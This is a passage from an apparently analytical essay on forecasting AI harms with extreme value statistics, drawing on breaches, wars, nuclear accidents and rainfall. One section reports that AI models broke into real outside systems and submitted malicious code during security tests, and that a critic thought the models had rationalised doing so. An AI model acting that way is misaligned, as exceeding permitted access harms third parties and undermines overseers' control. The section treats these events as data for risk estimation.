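The analyst would also need a severity cutoff above which the record is nearly complete. In countries with a strong press, the record might be nearly complete for accidents that kill several people. It probably isn't for privacy violations of any size, because the victims may never learn of them.

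A third requirement is a rule for attributing harm to AI. A broad rule would count every loss in which an AI tool played a part, while a narrow one would count only losses that would not have happened without the tool. The two rules could give very different totals for fraud, because criminals were impersonating people's relatives long before they could clone voices. Paeth and colleagues point out that applying the narrow rule requires knowing what would have happened without AI, which may be impossible.

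The rule matters even more for a single large event. One entry concerns the reported role of an AI-enabled targeting system in a deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school in February 2026. Depending on the rule, the data would include all the deaths from the strike or none, and a heavy-tailed fit can depend on one such observation.

Finally, the forecast needs data on exposure, such as miles driven by robotaxis or conversations with chatbots. Without it, an analyst can estimate the share of recorded harms that exceed some size, but not how many harms of that size to expect when use doubles. Exposure data would also help show whether a rise in annual incident counts comes from more use or from more danger per use.

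### Models that entered real systems during tests

Several events in 2026 were alarming but caused little recorded harm. In July, OpenAI models reportedly compromised the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's Claude models also broke into real outside systems. Anthropic blamed the test's setup, according to MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026). The instructions wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access, and a made-up target shared its name with a real website. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, though the institute says no harm resulted.

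The three collections treat such events differently. The AI Incident Database includes near harms, so a break-in counts as one incident, like any other entry. Under the OECD's definitions, a break-in that caused no harm would be a hazard rather than an incident. The MIT scale rates the harm caused, so a break-in with no known loss belongs at or near the bottom. It would rate higher only if the model counted unauthorised access as a harm in itself.

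A low rating correctly describes the damage but omits what the event revealed about the risk. If a break-in of this kind had a 1% chance of causing a $100 million loss, the expected loss would be $1 million, while the recorded loss is zero. In a threshold model, the event would fall below the cutoff and have no effect on the estimated tail, no matter how many similar events followed.

Near misses can still help to estimate how often dangerous situations arise, and road-safety researchers have methods for this. The record would have to include how far the model got, what stopped it and how many tests of that kind took place. It would also help to know the cause. If the faulty setup was mainly to blame, better-isolated tests should prevent most repeats, but if the models disregarded evidence that their targets were real, the same behaviour could occur after release. The critic Tim Hua argued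 that the models had rationalised their actions, and urged Anthropic to examine their internal states before deciding what they had believed.

MIT classes only 2% of recorded incidents as occurring before deployment. This may be because tests rarely cause harm, but outsiders are also unlikely to hear about an incident during testing unless the developer or the victim discloses it.

### Which reporting laws could help

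As of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted laws requiring companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI (Wei and Heim, 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*). China's 2023 regulation requires companies to report illegal content and to give users a way to report problems. That may produce many reports, but they would mostly concern what a model wrote rather than the damage that followed.

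The EU's AI Act is more relevant because it requires companies to report "serious incidents" to national authorities. California's SB 53, which covers certain incidents at developers of the most advanced models, took effect on 1 January 2026. Williams and Scurrell object that both laws set high thresholds for reporting, and they are right if the goal is to count all harms. But a tail fit needs only the events above a fixed size, so a high threshold would matter little if companies reported every case above it and authorities published the deaths and financial losses. There might still be too few cases for a reliable estimate for many years.

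Laws that require reports only after serious harm would leave out most near misses. Wei and Heim compare nine industries with established reporting systems and find that one system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because people are reluctant to volunteer information to an agency that might fine them. US aviation has at least eight separate voluntary programmes for groups such as pilots, technicians and air traffic controllers. A similar channel for AI developers could collect reports of test break-ins that no law requires them to disclose.

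Aviation also shows how to measure underreporting. One study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States were reported to the authorities, through one central system and at least ten others. If analysts had an equivalent estimate for AI incidents every year, they could work out how much of the rise from 149 to 362 came from better reporting.

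## Fitted loss tails in other hazards

For hazards older than AI, researchers have records that give deaths, dollars or stolen files for each event. Tail fits to those records show how well the method does with more data, and whether AI forecasters could borrow an exponent from another hazard while they lack one of their own. (As before, the alphas are lower by one than the density exponents that some papers quote.)

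### Data breaches

*Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) studied 956 thefts and leaks of personal data, mostly in the United States, from 2000 to 2008. For breaches of more than about 70,000 records, they estimated an alpha of 0.7 ± 0.1. The number of breaches rose explosively until July 2006 and then levelled off, but the distribution of their sizes stayed the same throughout.

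When alpha is below 1, the total number of stolen records grows faster than the number of breaches. At an alpha of 0.7, doubling the number of breaches multiplies the number of stolen records by about 2.7. Maillart and Sornette point out that the internet would therefore seem to become less safe even if the risk from each breach never changed.

Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, fitted 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records from January 2007 to April 2015. The number of these breaches per year was stable at about 76, but alpha fell from 0.57 to 0.37. A breach of more than 100,000 records has a 4% chance of exceeding 10 million under the 2008 fit and a 13% chance under the later fit.

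The later study also found a maximum breach size, of about 200 million records. The largest breaches clustered below it, and a model with an upper limit fitted far better than one without (p ≈ 10⁻⁷). The limit seemed to be rising, and Wheatley and colleagues expected it to reach about 300 million within five years.

In September 2016 Yahoo disclosed a breach of 500 million accounts. It then disclosed another, from 2013, which it eventually said had affected all 3 billion of its accounts. The 2013 breach was ten times the forecast maximum, and about 80% of the total the study's most pessimistic model expected from all large breaches between 2015 and 2019. It happened during the period the researchers analysed, but nobody had reported it yet.

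Wheatley and colleagues had warned of this possibility, writing that EVT cannot account for a kind of event absent from the data and noting that Facebook alone held data on 1.4 billion people. The simpler 2008 model, which had no maximum, did better. With 76 large breaches a year, it implies a roughly 30% chance of a breach of 3 billion records within a decade.

Researchers also disagree about whether breaches were getting worse. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, in *Hype and Heavy Tails* (2016), found no increase in the size or frequency of US breaches over a decade, and fitted the sizes with a lognormal. They included small breaches, which Wheatley and colleagues left out, so the largest breaches could have been growing while the typical breach stayed the same size. But when the tail is this heavy, a few giant breaches late in the series can also look like a trend.

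The number of stolen records is a poor measure of financial harm. At the average cost of $213 per record that Wheatley and colleagues cite, the theft of 3 billion records from Yahoo would have cost about $640 billion. Verizon, which was buying Yahoo's main business when Yahoo disclosed the breaches, cut its price by $350 million. That reduction leaves out users' losses, but it is hard to believe those losses account for the whole difference. If the cost of a breach rises only with the square root of its size, an alpha of 0.37 for records becomes 0.74 for dollars.

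### Another attack like 11 September 2001

Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, tested whether the September 11 attack on New York was an outlier. It killed nearly six times as many people as the next largest attack in their database. They removed it from a list of 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007, resampled the rest 10,000 times, and fitted the tail above ten deaths each time.

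The power law had an alpha of 1.4 and gave a 30% chance of at least one attack that large in those 40 years. A lognormal gave 11%, and a stretched exponential, whose tail eventually falls faster than any power law, gave 19%. The data were insufficient to distinguish the three models. Clauset and Woodard concluded that the size of the attack was not statistically surprising under any of them.

They then forecast the chance of another such attack between 2012 and 2021.

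| Deadly attacks per year | Power law | Stretched exponential | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 12% | 7% | 4% |
| 2,000, as in 2007 | 46% | 31% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 94% | 82% | 64% |

The number of attacks affects the forecast more than the choice of tail does, and EVT cannot predict that number. No single terrorist attack in those years killed as many people. At 2,000 attacks a year, the power law gave that outcome a 54% chance and the lognormal 81%, so a decade without such an attack shifts the odds toward the lognormal by a factor of only 1.5.

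Other statisticians, invited by the journal to comment, questioned whether attacks are independent and come from one distribution (Paddock, 2013, *Editorial*). The paper's own results also cast doubt on a single distribution. International attacks make up 12% of the data and have a much heavier tail, with an alpha of 0.93. Fitted separately, they give a 48% chance of an attack as large as that on New York, compared with 30% for all attacks together. Both estimates can't be right, since the full set includes every international attack. An analyst who fitted one tail to fraud, robotaxi crashes and AI-assisted hacking could make the same mistake.

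### Whether war has declined since 1945

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the "long peace", the lack of wars between great powers since 1945, a central example in his 2011 book on the decline of violence. The essayist and statistician Nassim Taleb called the long peace a statistical illusion. AI forecasters will face the same question after any quiet period, when they must judge whether the risk has fallen or the quiet is due to chance.

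Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. For the 331 with more than 25,000 deaths, they estimated a xi of 1.5, equivalent to an alpha of 0.67. That implies an infinite mean, which the size of the world's population rules out.

Their solution is to stretch the scale before fitting the tail. If Y is the number of deaths, L the lower threshold and H the world's population, they calculate

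Z = L − H ln[(H − Y)/(H − L)]

When Y is small compared with H, Z nearly equals Y. As Y approaches H, Z goes to infinity, so an unbounded tail can be fitted to Z without contradiction. Converting the fitted tail back to deaths gives a finite average, which Cirillo and Taleb call the shadow mean. When they scale past deaths to today's population, the shadow mean is 1.9 to 2.9 times the average in the data, depending on the threshold.

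The method makes the mean finite but still relies on extrapolation. The deadliest conflict in the data, measured by share of world population, killed 19%. Much of the shadow mean comes from the range above 19%, where there are no observations and the analysis assumes that the same power law continues almost to extinction.

Cirillo and Taleb also found that conflicts killing more than 5 million people were 93 years apart on average. If such conflicts occur at random, a gap of 60 years or more is slightly more likely than not. Cirillo and Taleb say the data neither support nor refute a structural change in violence.

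*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) reports a similar result for 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The sizes of the 51 largest fit a power law with an alpha of 0.53. Nineteen wars before 1940 each killed more than 26,625 soldiers, about one every six years. Five wars from 1940 to 2003 were that large, or one every 13 years. In simulations where the underlying risk of war stayed constant, 62% of histories contained a stretch at least that long and that peaceful. The present pattern would have to last about another century to become statistically significant.

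The 62% figure includes quiet stretches anywhere in the simulated history. If the 24 large wars had fallen at random over the 181 years, the chance of five or fewer in the last 64 would be about 10%. The 10% figure is appropriate only for someone who had a reason to choose the 1940s before seeing the data. Pinker gives such reasons in *Fooled by Belligerence*, a reply to an earlier article by Taleb. He points out that conquest of territory has almost vanished, that conscription and military spending relative to GDP have fallen, and that scholars noticed many of these changes decades ago.

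Pinker also says the long peace describes the past and is not a forecast. In his view, war may have become less likely while the worst possible war became more destructive. A tail fitted to historical war deaths can't rule out that combination, because the data include no nuclear war between great powers.

Other statisticians do find a change. *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) modelled the sizes of all the wars instead of only the largest, and put the most likely break at 1950. Nygård told Science Norway that wars after the Korean War killed a quarter as many people as those before it. The date is uncertain. An earlier analysis by Cunen and Hjort pointed to 1965, according to PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019) found changes around the 1830s, 1910, 1950 and 1994.

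These results are compatible with Clauset's. There have been enough ordinary wars to establish that they have become smaller, but too few of the largest wars to tell whether the tail has changed. For AI too, it would be much easier to establish that typical harm had fallen than that the risk of the worst harm had fallen.

In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) divided each year's deaths in a war by the previous year's. In any further year of fighting, deaths have about a 10% chance of doubling and a 1% chance of rising at least tenfold. A model that multiplies randomly drawn ratios of this kind reproduces the sizes of past civil wars, while a model without escalation does not. Very large civil wars tend to de-escalate, but the data show no such tendency in wars between states, which helps explain why the sizes of those wars have a heavier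 tail.

The model's individual forecasts are imprecise even though the mechanism is known. For a hypothetical civil war in the United States, China, India or Nigeria, most forecasts fall between 1,000 and 1 million deaths.

### Nuclear accidents and "dragon kings"

All the fits so far assume that the largest events come from the same mechanism as the smaller ones. Didier Sornette, a co-author of both breach studies, uses the term "dragon king" for an extreme event that comes from a different mechanism, such as a failure that becomes self-reinforcing past some threshold.

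*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) looks for dragon kings among 174 accidents at nuclear facilities since 1946. It measures radiation on a scale where each point means a tenfold increase. Accidents between 2 and 5 follow a power law. The four above 5 (Chernobyl, Fukushima, Three Mile Island and Kyshtym, a Soviet accident in 1957) all lie between 7 and 8. A model with a separate cluster for the largest accidents fitted better than a single power law, with a p-value of 0.04.

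This is weak evidence by itself. The test used only 15 accidents, and the researchers chose a model with a cluster after seeing one in the graph. The usual p-value calculation is also unreliable when one model adds a separate group to the other. For financial cost, the corresponding test gave p-values of about 0.09 to 0.11. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) examines both measures and concludes that the largest nuclear accidents are dragon kings, though it notes that the shape of the data weakens the tests.

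The physical argument is stronger, because an accident can become uncontrollable once several safeguards have failed. The attack on New York stood out at least as much from the other attacks, but it was consistent with an ordinary heavy tail and needed no such explanation. A gap between the largest event and the rest is therefore not enough to identify a dragon king.

For nuclear accidents since 1980 that cost more than $20 million, Wheatley and colleagues estimated an alpha of about 0.55. Using a heavier tail for the largest losses, they estimated a 50% chance of another accident as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. With the plain power law and the same accident rate, that period is about 85 years. In the journal version, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017) widened the estimate to between 60 and 150 years. Even under the original forecast, the chance of ten years without such an accident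 is 87%, so the record since the forecast is too short to show which figure is closest.

The average yearly cost of nuclear accidents depends on how much the worst possible accident could cost, which nobody knows. It is about $1.5 billion if no accident can cost more than Fukushima, and $5.5 billion if the worst can cost ten times as much.

After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, nuclear accidents became less frequent and the median cost of those above the threshold fell from $283 million to $77 million, but the tail of the cost distribution became much heavier. The researchers suggest that better controls suppressed moderate accidents without preventing extreme ones. More complete reporting of small accidents would also have lowered the median. If the first explanation is right, forecasters could be wrong to treat a fall in routine AI failures as evidence that catastrophic ones have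 become less likely.

The study also shows the danger of relying on severity ratings like those in the AI databases. The official nuclear scale stops at 7, but Fukushima would have needed a rating between 10 and 11 to match its cost. Only about 40% of the accidents in the study had a rating.

### What a borrowed exponent would imply

Suppose an AI forecaster knew how many incidents would exceed some level of harm and wanted to know how many would exceed 100 times that level. Under a pure power law, the share is 100^(−alpha). Borrowing the exponents above gives these answers:

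| Source of the exponent | Unit | Alpha | Share above 100 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist attacks, 1968–2007 | Deaths | 1.4 | 0.16% |
| Data breaches, 2000–2008 | Records | 0.7 | 4% |
| Armed conflicts since AD 1 | Deaths | 0.67 | 5% |
| Nuclear accidents since 1980 | Dollars | 0.55 | 8% |
| Wars between states, 1823–2003 | Battle deaths | 0.53 | 9% |
| Data breaches, as of 2015 | Records | 0.37 | 18%, ignoring the maximum |

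The highest share is more than 100 times the lowest. Two fits to data breaches differ by more than a factor of four. Averaging the exponents would not help, because nothing suggests that AI harms are an equal mixture of these hazards.

The list is also biased towards heavy tails. Researchers study wars and reactor accidents partly because a few events dominate the total. The list omits car crashes and workplace injuries, which have much lighter tails because one event rarely harms more than a few people. Some AI harms are more like these than like wars or reactor accidents.

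Borrowing a loss tail fitted to another hazard makes more sense when AI changes how often a known kind of event happens but not how large it can become. If criminals use AI to break into more companies, the number of records each company holds still limits the size of each theft, so past breach data remain relevant. The argument fails if AI lets one attacker hit thousands of companies at once, or if the harm comes from an AI system acting on its own, because the older data include no comparable events.

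### Operational losses at banks

Bank regulators have already tried to base decisions on tails of this kind. The Basel II rules let large banks use their own models, often based on EVT, to calculate how much capital they needed to cover operational losses, which come from fraud, lawsuits, failed systems and similar causes. The capital had to cover a yearly loss that had only a one in 1,000 chance of being exceeded.

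Suppose a bank has ten years of records, with ten losses above $1 million in each year. The target is then roughly the size that one loss in 10,000 exceeds. If the 100 recorded losses give an alpha of 1, the estimate is $10 billion. The standard error of alpha is 0.1, and the estimate would be $4.3 billion with an alpha of 1.1 or $28 billion with an alpha of 0.9. No bank could plan around a requirement that uncertain, and a bank that preferred a lower figure could find a defensible model that produced one.

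In March 2016 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international banking rules, proposed replacing the models with a simple formula based on a bank's income and its average past losses. Peters, Shevchenko and Hassani (2016), in *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach*, objected that the formula was itself unstable and responded poorly to actual risk. It could also require more capital from a merged bank than from its two halves combined. They wanted to keep the internal models and standardise how banks built them.

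*Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach* (2016), by risk managers at Intesa Sanpaolo and Credit Suisse, found that the proposed formula generally made capital requirements vary more between banks than models fitted to their loss data had. The risk managers also complained that a bank could no longer reduce its requirement by managing risk better. The banks had an interest in keeping their own models, but the complaint holds for any formula that depends mainly on a bank's size.

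In December 2017 the Committee adopted a revised formula that lets national regulators ignore a bank's past losses and base the requirement only on the size and type of its business. Regulators gave up information about risk to get a number that banks could not dispute. They had far better loss data than anyone has for AI, so their choice is a warning against basing AI insurance or liability rules on a fitted tail.

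### Crashes estimated from near misses

Road-safety researchers avoid waiting for losses by using cameras or simulations to measure how close vehicles come to colliding, then extrapolating from near misses to crashes. A common measure is time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction, so a crash corresponds to zero.

*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) describes how researchers reverse the sign of each time, so that the most dangerous encounters have the highest values, and fit a GPD to the values above a threshold. The fitted chance of reaching zero is the chance that a near miss becomes a crash. *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023) explains that scaling up from the observation period to a longer one then gives the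 expected number of crashes.

Suppose a near miss is defined as a time to collision below 1.5 seconds. If a junction has 200 near misses a week and the fitted sigma is 0.4 seconds, the chance that a near miss becomes a crash is [1 + 1.5 xi/0.4]^(−1/xi).

| Fitted xi | Chance of a crash per near miss | Crashes per year |
|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| −0.25 | 1 in 66,000 | 0.16 |
| −0.30 | None | 0 |

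In the last row, the fitted upper limit is below zero seconds, so the model gives a crash zero probability. Near misses are plentiful, so xi is easier to estimate here than for wars, but the forecast is just as sensitive to xi.

*Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) lists as advantages that the approach needs no crash records and does not assume a fixed ratio of near misses to crashes. The approach does assume that the process is smooth enough for the trend in near misses to extend to crashes. A driver who brakes late and a driver who never looks up may both hit the car in front, but only the late braker is likely to have had a series of near misses beforehand.

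These crash forecasts can be checked within a few years, unlike most forecasts in this section, because crashes happen regularly at busy junctions. The 2026 paper cites two studies in which EVT predicted crash frequency more accurately than regression models. The comparison does not show how large EVT's errors were.

The method could apply almost unchanged to robotaxis, which record the distance and speed of everything around them. For models that break out of a test environment, the share of an attack's steps that the model completed could replace time to collision, which is measured in seconds. But seconds are all the same length, whereas the last step of an attack may be much harder than all the others. Researchers would also need a count of attempts and enough cases of actual harm to check the forecasts.

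Even then, the result would only be a frequency. Time to collision indicates whether two cars will touch, not how many people will die. Road researchers can accept this because the number of people in the vehicles limits the deaths in most crashes. The harm from an AI system that gets into a hospital network or a power grid has no such obvious limit, so a forecaster would still need to fit a separate tail for severity.

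## How extrapolation from a short history goes wrong

A tail borrowed from another hazard may not fit AI, but a tail fitted to AI's own short history has problems too. Statisticians have studied most of these problems in rainfall, rivers and heat. A longer record would reduce some of the errors, but others would remain because the record describes conditions that no longer hold.

### Sampling error

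Suppose an analyst has 50 exceedances, the minimum that Clauset and colleagues suggest, and estimates xi at 0.7. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) gives the large-sample variance of this estimate as (1 + xi)²/n. The standard error is therefore 1.7/√50, or about 0.24, and the 95% interval for xi is 0.7 ± 1.96 × 0.24, or about 0.23 to 1.17.

With u and sigma both fixed at 1, the size that one exceedance in 1,000 surpasses is

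x = 1 + (1,000^xi − 1)/xi

| xi | 1,000^xi | Size exceeded once in 1,000 exceedances |
|---|---|---|
| 0.229 | 4.9 | 18 |
| 0.7 | 126 | 179 |
| 1.171 | 3,258 | 2,800 |

The top of the range is about 155 times the bottom, and the distribution that gives the top value has an infinite mean. Holding sigma fixed exaggerates the range a little, because samples that give a high xi tend to give a low sigma. Accounting for this relationship narrows the range to roughly 20 to 2,000.

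Only more exceedances would really narrow the range, and it narrows slowly as they are added. With 200 exceedances and the same estimate of xi, the range would be about 52 to 690. With 5,000 it would be 139 to 233, which is narrow enough for an engineer to use, but no AI incident database has 5,000 severe losses.

The variance formula understates the error in small samples. Belzile and Davison warn that the estimates can then have a large bias, and they recommend having at least about 20 exceedances before fitting a curve. For climate data, *The Effect of a Short Observational Record on the Statistics* (Zeder) finds that short records generally lead to return levels that are too low. *Estimating changes in temperature extremes from millennial scale climate simulations* (Huang, 2015) finds that estimates can be very poor when the series is no longer than the return period of interest. For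 a once-in-20-years AI accident, every available series is shorter than the return period.

### The choice of threshold

The interval above assumes a fixed threshold, but the analyst has to choose it. In *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes*, Murphy, Tawn and Varty (2023) reanalyse 154 storm peaks on the River Nidd in England from 1934 to 1969. The estimate of xi is about 0.5 with a low threshold, which implies a power-law tail with infinite variance, but about −0.5 with a high threshold, which implies a finite upper limit.

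Analysts usually choose a threshold and then calculate error bars without accounting for uncertainty in that choice. Murphy and colleagues tested this practice on simulated samples of 1,000 observations, for which they knew the true size of a one-in-100,000 event. The usual 95% intervals contained that size only 79% of the time. They propose resampling the data many times, choosing a new threshold for each resample, and including the resulting variation in the interval. This raised coverage to 94% and made the intervals 62% wider on average. For samples drawn from a bell curve, it raised coverage from 51% to 76%, still well below the intended 95%.

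Belzile and Davison compared most of the published methods for choosing a threshold on 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padua, covering 1878 to 2016. When they fitted a GPD above each method's threshold, the estimated 100-year rainfall was between 108 and 125 mm. Methods that assume a power law gave estimates from 48 to 348 mm, and the routine of Clauset and colleagues gave 146 mm. The methods disagreed this much even though the record covers 139 years, so estimating a 100-year event required no extrapolation beyond the length of the data. The GPD fits probably agree better because the scale parameter sigma can adjust when the shape parameter xi is wrong, whereas a pure power law has only its exponent.

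### A lognormal mistaken for a power law

Choosing the wrong kind of tail can matter as much as misjudging its parameters. *Scale-free networks are rare* (2018) reports that a lognormal fitted the number of links per node at least as well as a power law in 88% of the network data sets it examined. Researchers had for years used a power law to describe many networks.

When a power law is fitted to lognormal data, the error appears only beyond the data. For example, suppose event sizes follow a lognormal distribution, and their natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 2.5. The threshold for the top 0.1% of events is then 6.75 times the threshold for the top 1%, and a power law through those two points has an alpha of 1.2. Under the power law, a one-in-a-million event is 308 times the top-0.1% threshold, compared with 64 times under the lognormal. The true chance of an event at least 308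 times that threshold is about 1 in 27 million.

The opposite error is to infer an upper limit that doesn't exist, which makes people feel safe. Belzile and Davison explain that the tail of a bell curve has xi = 0 only in the limit, and approaches it so slowly that any practical fit gives a negative xi. By their formula, the best match near the top 1% has a xi of about −0.13, which implies an upper limit 5.3 standard deviations above the mean, although a bell curve has no limit.

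More data will show which curve is right only if they include events more extreme than those already observed. Until then, forecasters should report the result under every curve that passes the tests, as Clauset and Woodard did for terrorism.

### Averages that are too low

When losses have a heavy tail, the average past loss is usually lower than the true mean, because most short records lack the rare, very large losses that make up much of that mean. Someone who plans around the past average because they distrust tail fits may therefore underestimate expected losses.

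Suppose losses follow a power law with an alpha of 1.1 and a minimum of $1 million. The true mean is $11 million, and about two thirds of it comes from the top 1% of losses. A record of 50 losses has a 61% chance of containing none of that top 1%, and the average loss in such records is about $3.8 million.

This is why Cirillo and Taleb calculate a "shadow" mean from a fitted tail. For war deaths not scaled to today's population, it was 1.6 to 7.5 times the average in the data. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) justifies using the tail exponent to estimate the mean because the exponent's estimate is much less noisy than the sample mean. To test the estimate's stability, Cirillo and Taleb deleted up to a tenth of the large conflicts at random, 100,000 times. Xi, the inverse of the tail exponent, stayed above 1 in more than 99% of the trials. Deleting events can show that a fit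 doesn't depend on a few of them, but not how a war larger than any on record would change the estimate.

### Known and unknown ceilings

The shadow mean is finite only because the number of deaths has an upper limit. For war, that limit is known well enough that raising it from 7.2 billion people to 9 billion changes Cirillo and Taleb's main estimate by about 9%.

In *A case for a reassessment of the risks of extreme hydrological hazards*, Sisson, Pericchi and Coles (2005) fitted models to daily rainfall at the airport of San Juan, Puerto Rico. One model gave a 1,000-year level of about 1,400 mm in a day, but hydrologists had told them that such figures were physically unrealistic. Forcing the shape parameter xi to be negative would impose a limit, but it would also make the tail thinner at levels well below that limit. Instead, they truncated the fitted distribution at a chosen maximum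 m, dividing the probability of staying below each level by the probability of staying below m. This way, the tail can remain heavy almost up to m.

They advise bounding the tail only when the limit is certain. A 2015 estimate of the maximum breach size supports this advice, because Yahoo's losses had already exceeded it tenfold. A benchmark's maximum possible score is a certain limit. The limits on a financial loss are less certain, because although a company cannot pay out more than it owns, its customers can lose more than that.

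### Clustered events and changing exposure

A fault in one widely used AI model could cause incidents at hundreds of companies in the same week. An analyst who treats those incidents as independent will overestimate how much information the data contain. If the 50 exceedances in the first example came in ten clusters of five nearly identical incidents, they would carry about as much information as ten observations. The 95% interval for xi would then run from −0.35 to 1.75, a range that includes both tails with an upper limit and tails with an infinite mean.

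In Belzile and Davison's simulations, correlation between successive observations hardly affected the choice of threshold, but ignoring it badly biased the return levels. The traditional remedy is to keep only the largest event in each cluster of correlated events. For AI, it may make more sense to add up the losses in a cluster and count them as one event, since an insurer has to pay all of them at once. Both methods require a record of which incidents had the same cause.

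Growth in use changes the forecast even if the risk of each use stays constant. If the use of AI doubles every year, next year's use will roughly equal all past use combined, so an accident expected about once in the whole history of AI so far should be expected about once next year. More users per system can also make each failure larger, which shifts the whole distribution of losses upward.

The usual correction is to divide by exposure, but people disagree about how to do it. When Cirillo and Taleb scaled past wars to today's population, the average gap between wars killing more than 5 million people fell from 93 years to 35. They point out that scaling makes ancient wars look larger and can create an apparent decline in violence. An AI analyst would similarly have to choose between measuring harm per conversation, per user or per year.

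### When the event has never happened

If a mechanism has not yet operated, the record contains no events from it to fit. The dragon kings proposed for nuclear accidents and the rare kinds of prompt in the language-model experiments both pose this problem. In such cases, the data can give at most an upper bound on how often the event occurs.

If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, its probability per trial is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three. If the event has probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n, which equals 5% when p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons for n above 30. For example, after 100 operations without a death, a surgeon can claim only that the risk is probably below 3%.

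The bound applies to the rate per trial, so the number of catastrophes it allows grows with the number of trials. If a billion conversations pass without a catastrophe, the upper bound on the rate is three per billion. Ten billion conversations the next year could then include 30 catastrophes without exceeding that rate.

The rule is weaker still when the systems change each year, because p is no longer the same in every trial. Suppose no AI system has caused a certain kind of disaster in ten years. Treating the years as equivalent trials gives an upper bound of 26% on the annual probability (the 3/n approximation gives 30%). But if the latest systems are so different that only the past year is relevant, n is 1 and the exact bound is 95%. The older years count only to the extent that someone can argue that the old systems were at least as dangerous as the latest ones.

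The rule can also be too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* explains that this gets worse when people combine several such bounds. If 1,000 trials produced none of ten kinds of accident, adding the ten bounds gives an upper bound of 3% on the chance of any of them, although the same trials support a bound of 0.3%.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback's *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* uses Bayesian priors, which let an analyst add knowledge from other sources. If a surgeon has had no events in 100 operations, a prior equivalent to 900 earlier event-free trials would lower the upper bound on the event rate from 3% to about 0.3%. With such a prior for a new AI system, nearly all the reassurance would come from the prior, and someone would have to justify treating those 900 trials as relevant.

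### Survivorship and the "anthropic shadow"

Some events are missing from the historical record because they would have left nobody to record them. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this makes catastrophes that kill all observers look rarer than they are.

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a simple model to show how survival biases the historical record. Let P be the chance that a catastrophe occurs in some past period, and Q the chance that humans exist afterwards if it does. By Bayes' rule, the chance that surviving humans find the catastrophe in their past is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). If P is 50% and Q is 10%, this is 9%. Survivors who treated that 9% as the true risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

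*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) denies that there is such a bias. One argument against it is that survival is itself evidence. Suppose P is 50% in one world and 5% in another, and Q is 10% in both. A history with survivors and no catastrophe has a 50% chance in the dangerous world and a 95% chance in the safer one, so it favours the safer world by almost two to one. Believers in the shadow first assume that there are survivors. The two chances then become 91% and 99%, and the quiet history is almost no evidence for either world over the other. The two sides disagree about whether our own existence counts as an observation or has to be taken for granted.

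*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) gives a bound that avoids observer selection bias. If something regularly destroyed planets, observers would tend to find themselves on planets that formed early, but Earth formed relatively late. Tegmark and Bostrom conclude with 99.9% confidence that natural events of this kind strike less than once in a billion years. Their argument does not help with AI, which did not exist for nearly all of that time. AI's history is so short that, even without an anthropic shadow, the rule of three would give only weak bounds.

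### Rain in Venezuela, December 1999

On 15 December 1999, more than 410 mm of rain fell in one day at Maiquetía airport on the Venezuelan coast, almost three times the previous record. The resulting disaster killed an estimated 30,000 people, according to *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling* (Coles and Pericchi, 2003). An earlier analysis had fitted the Gumbel distribution, in which xi is zero, to each year's highest daily rainfall before 1999. That fit implied a return period of more than 17 million years for such a day.

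Coles and Pericchi reanalysed the rainfall data from before the disaster, and Sisson and colleagues later extended the work. The table shows how the return period of the 1999 rainfall depends on the model.

| Model fitted to data from before the event | Return period in years |
|---|---|
| Gumbel, best-fitting parameters | 17,600,000 |
| Gumbel, Bayesian | 2,170,000 |
| Generalized extreme value, best-fitting parameters | 4,280 |
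| Generalized extreme value, Bayesian | 660 |
| Daily rainfall above a threshold, Bayesian | 260 |
| The same, with two seasons | 130 |

Most of the change came from estimating the shape parameter xi from the data instead of fixing it at zero. That step cut the return period by a factor of about 4,000. The Gumbel-tail forecasts for language models also fix xi at zero.

The Bayesian return periods are shorter because they average the probability of the event over all plausible parameter values, and the heavier tails dominate the average. If two tails are equally credible and one gives a yearly chance of 1 in 4,000 and the other 1 in 200, the average is about 1 in 380. Switching to daily rainfall data added heavy storms that were not the largest of their year. The last model allowed the wet and dry seasons to have different tails. It gave a day of such extreme rainfall about a one-in-three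 chance within 50 years, compared with 1 in 350,000 under the original fit.

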